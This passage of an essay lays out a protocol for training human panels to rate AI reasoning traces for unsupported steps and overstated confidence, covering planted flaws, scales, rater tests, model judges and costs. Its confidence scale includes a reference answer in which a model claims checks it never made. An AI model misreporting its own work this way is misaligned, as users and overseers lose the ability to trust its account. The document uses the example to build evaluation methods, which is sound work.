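This is worth testing because human raters and a model judge can assign the same defect to different attributes. Sayyad and colleagues planted a defect in eight audio recordings by cutting off the peaks of the sound wave. The human raters' average score for audio clarity fell on all eight, and their average score for natural-sounding speech fell on none. The model judge lowered its score for natural-sounding speech on four and its score for clarity on none.

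Such narrow definitions will miss other faults, including some that no model has made yet. Raters therefore need a box where they can note other problems without affecting the scores. If the same complaint keeps coming up, the panel can define a new attribute and find references for it. Users' comparisons of models are another source of terms. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) collected 40 public comparisons from reviews, forums and blogs, and extracted the criteria the writers had used.

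### Scales and reference traces

Raters mark, yes or no, whether each step is unsupported. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared yes-or-no criteria with three-level ones for judging long research reports. Agreement between people and model judges, measured by macro F1 (which weights each category equally), averaged 0.73 with two levels and 0.55 with three. Much of that difference could come from having fewer categories, since guessing would score about 0.50 with two equally common categories and 0.33 with three. As a share of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement, the scores were about 46% with two levels and 32% with three. Yes-or-no marks also lose little information here, because raters' marks can be counted to give each trace a graded score.

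Overstated confidence comes in degrees, so it gets a scale from 0 to 5. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), 12 people and six model judges agreed with each other best on a 0–5 scale and worst on a 0–10 scale. Here are reference answers for the faultless trace above:

| Score | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "97 is probably prime." | The trace supports odds of 10 in 12 |
| 1 | "97 is almost certainly prime." | Slightly too strong |
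| 3 | "97 is prime." | The doubt has disappeared |
| 5 | "97 is prime. I tried every possible factor." | The model claims checks it didn't make |

The reference examples for unsupported steps should be close calls, some just supported and some just unsupported. For example, "No prime up to 7 divides 97, so 97 is prime" counts as supported because a reader can work out why larger primes don't matter. "No prime up to 5 divides 97, so 97 is prime" counts as unsupported because it skips 7.

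A real panel would need references from each subject it rates. It would probably also need more references near the bottom of the confidence scale, where the mushroom panel lacked them.

Any laboratory can mix the same geosmin solution, but there is no such standard for qualities of reasoning such as overstated confidence. Anyone can check the references about 97 by counting the primes or finding the counterexample 27, but references on a medical or political question would rest on agreement between experts, who may share a mistake. A score of 3 then means only that an answer seems about as overstated as the reference. To show that the scale measures something real, the developer would need an outside check, such as whether answers with high scores are wrong more often than their wording suggests.

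Raters don't necessarily apply standards just because they are printed on the form. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* describes a 2026 rating study whose form listed the range of scores to give, depending on how often a model switched between ethical frameworks. Only 23 of 90 ratings fell in the prescribed range. The form didn't mark the switches, so raters had to infer them from the text.

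### Making pairs that differ in one flaw

The panel leader needs many flawed traces like the one about 97, each paired with a sound version. Two subject experts first confirm that a trace is sound. Then one changes a single step, and the other checks the result. When the flaw is an unsupported step, the edit should preserve the length, tone and final answer, so that raters can't find the flaw from the style or by looking up the answer.

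Some edits are too easy to spot. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) edited 720 correct solutions to test whether a model judge reads the reasoning. One of its edits deletes the last quarter of the reasoning and puts the answer back on a new line, which leaves a visible break. Human raters would soon learn to look for that break.

Careful edits can go wrong too. When Park and colleagues planted errors in moral reasoning, two annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of cases, but 3.3% of the texts had a second, unintended one. People should check the edits, even if a model helps. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined pairs of sentences that differ in one feature of grammar. Model checkers flagged few of the pairs that people rejected, and those they did flag tended to be hard for language models. Filtering with a model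 could therefore keep bad pairs and remove difficult ones.

Raters may also mark a flawed step for the wrong reason. *EngTrace* (2025) planted 120 defects in sound engineering solutions and had model judges assess each affected step with and without its defect. A judge got credit only if it flagged the defective version and not the sound one. Sixty of the defects misstated a rule or formula without changing any digit, and none of the four judges labeled more than about a third of those as errors.

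*Tampered ML* (2026) plants flaws in research designs and distinguishes critiques that identify the planted flaw from those that identify another plausible one. Under such a rule, a rater who marks the step "It ends in 7" because the model never tested 7 would get no credit for finding the planted flaw.

The main objection to planted flaws is that they may not resemble natural ones. The speech study gives reason to worry about this, because the average correlation between raters on audio clarity was 0.47 when the set included planted defects, but 0.07 on natural recordings alone. The choice of problems can also make planted flaws unrepresentative. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) kept only 27 of 140 problems because it needed six correct versions of each trace, so its pairs probably come from problems that models find easy. A similar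 difficulty arises in training models, where *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that practice on planted errors did not teach models to correct themselves.

Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common error in natural traces from six models, so an editor who plants a flaw by removing a step is imitating a common fault. It is sensible to use both planted and natural flaws. Experts can collect natural flaws by checking ordinary traces, and the panel leader can report results for the two kinds separately. If raters find planted flaws easily but can't agree on natural ones, the developer shouldn't rely on their scores for ordinary output.

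### Choosing raters

The entry test has two sets of 24 trials. In each trial, a candidate reads three traces about different problems. The candidate picks the trace that contains an unsupported step in the first set and the one with overstated confidence in the second. Passing a set requires at least 13 correct answers. Someone who guesses has about a 3% chance of passing each set, and someone with a d-prime of 1 has about an 87% chance.

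Some researchers already test people before letting them annotate reasoning. *OMIBench* (2026) required candidates to agree with experts on at least 80% of 30 items. The difficulty of such a test depends on the mix of items. If 24 of the 30 were sound, a candidate who called everything sound would pass. A forced choice removes this problem.

*OMIBench* also required annotators to have competition experience and be at bronze medal level or above. Knowledge of the subject may well matter more than training in how to rate, but researchers don't seem to have compared the two. A panel leader could compare them by giving the entry test to experts and non-experts before and after the training. If untrained experts do better than trained non-experts, it makes sense to hire experts and shorten the training. In either case, the traces in the test should come from the subject the panel will rate.

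### Practice with known flaws

Training could take eight two-hour sessions. Most tasting panels get more, but this panel has only two attributes to learn. A grape juice panel in *Wine Characterisation with Spectral Information and Predictive Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had at least five sessions in two weeks to learn three attributes.

Raters first match flawed steps to the definitions, then rank answers by how overstated they are, and finally score whole traces. After each trace they learn whether it had a flaw, where it was and why it counts as one, since feedback helped the Czech readers and practice alone didn't. Half of the traces should be sound, so that raters don't simply become more suspicious.

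Lim and colleagues had participants locate an error and then choose its type from five options, three of which were never correct. The same exercise would show whether a rater understands a flaw or only senses that something is wrong. Training ends when raters do well on traces they haven't seen before, however many hours that takes.

Trained raters no longer represent ordinary users, so a developer still has to ask users what they like, as food companies ask consumers. But people don't always prefer the format that best helps them find faults. The 50 participants in the study by Lim and colleagues preferred traces laid out as plans or subproblems, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step traces.

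### Scoring ordinary traces

Raters score the two attributes in separate passes on different days, because the halo effect shrank in most model judges when they scored each attribute in a separate call. In the first pass, raters see the trace without the final answer and mark unsupported steps. In the second, they see the trace and the answer, and score confidence. They may use a calculator and look up sources, but they don't get an answer key, because it could be wrong or discourage careful reading.

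Separate passes risk halo dumping. A rater who can mark only unsupported steps may mark a step as unsupported because its wording is too confident. The box for other problems gives raters another place to record such complaints, but nobody has tested whether this is enough. The four-version traces would show whether halo dumping still occurs.

*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that splits AI agent traces into steps, shows raters questions written by the user, and reports kappa for each question. The tool can also show answers suggested by a model, but the panel shouldn't see these because they could bias every rater in the same direction.

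Comparisons suit the entry test because each trial has a known answer. For ordinary traces, scoring each one separately is probably safer. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had four open models judge pairs of chatbot responses, then rewrote the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time when they compared the two directly, but 9% of the time when they scored each from 1 to 7. When two responses followed the instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time but declared a tie in 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

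Some of this robustness may be insensitivity, since a judge that gives every response a 6 would also have stable scores. All the judges were models, so human raters might behave differently.

In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), four independent annotators compared pairs of texts that a model's direct scores ranked one way and scores derived from people's comparisons ranked the other way. The annotators agreed with the direct scores in all but one of the cases they didn't call a tie. But the direct scores came from a model and the comparisons came from people, so the difference in format may not be the reason.

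Comparing traces also takes more work than scoring them. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that comparing n items with one another in both orders takes n × (n − 1) judgments from each judge. For 400 traces, that is 159,600 judgments, whereas scoring each trace once takes 400. A developer could compare just a sample of the pairs but would lose some precision.

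### Checking raters and attributes

During the main work, each rater also receives 60 control traces and some hidden repeats. Each control trace comes from a different problem. An editor has made all four versions of it, and each rater sees only one, so nobody can find a flaw by comparing versions. The controls and repeats give the panel leader four checks on each rater:

| Check | Measure | Response to a poor result |
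|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | d-prime on the control traces | Retrain, and drop the rater if d-prime is below 0.7 again on new controls |
| Repeatability | Match between step marks, and average gap between confidence scores, on hidden repeats | Retrain, and drop the rater if the average gap stays above 1 point |
| Attribute separation | Change in the score for one attribute when only the other has a planted flaw | Go over the definitions and references |
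| Severity | Share of steps marked and mean confidence score, compared with the other raters | Adjust the scores |

These limits are judgment calls, so the panel leader should set them before the work starts. One bad result is not enough to drop a rater, because with 30 flawed and 30 sound traces, a measured d-prime of 1 has a margin of error of about 0.7. A rater who often disagrees with the others but finds the planted flaws should stay, because the others may be missing something.

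Raters remember text more easily than tastes, so hidden repeats should return after at least two weeks and with small changes. For example, the trace about 97 works equally well for 67, whose digits add up to 13.

It matters that the repeats are otherwise the same. *The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) found almost no agreement beyond chance between people rating how faithful a model's reasoning was to its evidence (kappa at most 0.018). Two people rated material in both Korean and English, and their scores shifted by 0.8 to 1.4 points between the languages. But the Korean and English material also came from different sources, so the shift could reflect the material rather than inconsistent raters.

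The panel leader should rewrite or drop an attribute if most trained raters can't detect its planted flaws, or if those flaws change the other attribute's score as much as its own. Low agreement on ordinary traces alone doesn't justify this, because the traces may hardly differ on the attribute. Adding naturally occurring flaws that experts have confirmed would help show whether raters can perceive the attribute.

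### Testing draft attributes with models

A developer can try out attributes on model judges before training anyone. An early system for this came from Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*. One model reads outputs from two others and proposes traits on which they differ, such as formal versus friendly. For each prompt, two model judges then say whether model A's output has more of the trait (+1), less (−1) or about the same (0). A trait has to pass two tests:

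- It is well defined if kappa between the judges is at least 0.2.
- It is differentiating if the average score is at least 0.05 away from zero. If A's output is friendlier on 40 of 100 prompts and B's on 30, the average is 0.10 and friendliness passes.

Dunlap and colleagues also want traits to predict which output users prefer, but a panel that describes reasoning doesn't need this.

The first test is lenient. The second checks whether an attribute separates models, but a panel has to distinguish individual traces. If two models skip steps equally often but on different prompts, the average score is zero and the attribute fails, even if the judges find every skipped step. *VibeCheck* can also produce different attributes each time it runs.

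A successor, *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), uses a fixed list of 40 traits by default. It treats whether a trait applies to a pair of responses and which response has more of it as separate questions, which helps to show where raters disagree. Two of the researchers labeled 101 pairs for "makes more confident statements". Their kappa was 0.10 on whether the trait applied and 0.40 on which response was more confident.

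Their list also includes "provides conclusions without full reasoning", which is close to unsupported steps. They measured how much more GPT-5.1-Chat does this than GPT-4o, on a scale from −1 to 1. The result was 0.58 with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and 0.05 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Both attributes in the protocol therefore resemble traits that raters disagree on when given only a short phrase. Definitions, references and practice might fix this, but a developer should be prepared for raters to keep disagreeing on either attribute.

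### How many raters, and what it costs

The right number of raters per trace depends on what the scores are for. Suppose that real differences between traces and the noise in one rater's scores each have a variance of 1. If k raters score each of n traces from a model, the standard error of the model's average score is

√(1/n + 1/(n × k))

With 600 ratings to spend, the choices are:

| Raters per trace | Traces | Standard error of the model's average | Reliability of one trace's score |
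|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.058 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.082 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.100 | 0.83 |

For comparing models, more traces are better than more raters, as long as the panel leader spreads each model's traces evenly across strict and lenient raters. For decisions about single traces, more raters are better.

Untrained people give noisy ratings, so a protocol that uses them needs more raters. *TasteBench* (2026) uses food ratings from 627 consumers who hardly agreed with each other (alpha = 0.077). The typical consumer ranked two products in the same order as the average of the rest of the panel 65% of the time. This rose to 68.5% for groups of three and 72.5% for groups of five. The average over the whole panel was quite stable, with a reliability of 0.825.

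Three raters per trace is a reasonable compromise for a panel that has to serve both purposes. The total cost is then

cost = w × (C × e + P × h + N × t) + v × (M × b + L)

Here w is the hourly pay of raters, and v is the hourly pay of experts and the panel leader. Of the C candidates who take an entry test of e hours, P train for h hours. The panel makes N ratings that take t hours each. Experts prepare M problems, which takes b hours per problem, and the leader works L hours.

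Suppose 20 candidates apply, eight join the panel, and they have to score 400 traces. Three ratings per trace make 1,200. The 60 control traces for each rater add 480, and 15 hidden repeats each add 120, for a total of 1,800. The experts prepare 264 problems: 144 for the entry test, 60 for practice and 60 for the controls. With assumed pay of $40 and $80 an hour, the costs are:

| Item | Calculation | Hours | Cost |
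|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | 20 candidates × 2.5 hours | 50 | $2,000 |
| Training | 8 raters × 16 hours | 128 | $5,120 |
| Rating | 1,800 ratings × 9 minutes for both passes | 270 | $10,800 |
| Preparing traces | 264 problems × 45 minutes | 198 | $15,840 |
| Panel leader | | 60 | $4,800 |
| Total | | 706 | $38,560 |

That is about $96 per trace. A second batch of 400 would cost about $40 per trace if the panel stays together, the experts prepare 60 new controls, and the leader works 20 hours. The time per rating is the least certain assumption. Nine minutes may be enough for ten steps of school mathematics, but a hard physics derivation could take an hour. At an hour per rating and the same pay, rating alone would cost $72,000.

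Few developers will pay this much for every trace they want to score. Sayyad and colleagues estimate that, for their recordings, human raters cost roughly a hundred times as much as a model judge. More realistically, the panel could score a few hundred traces for developers to check model judges against, and score new ones whenever the judge or the type of output changes.
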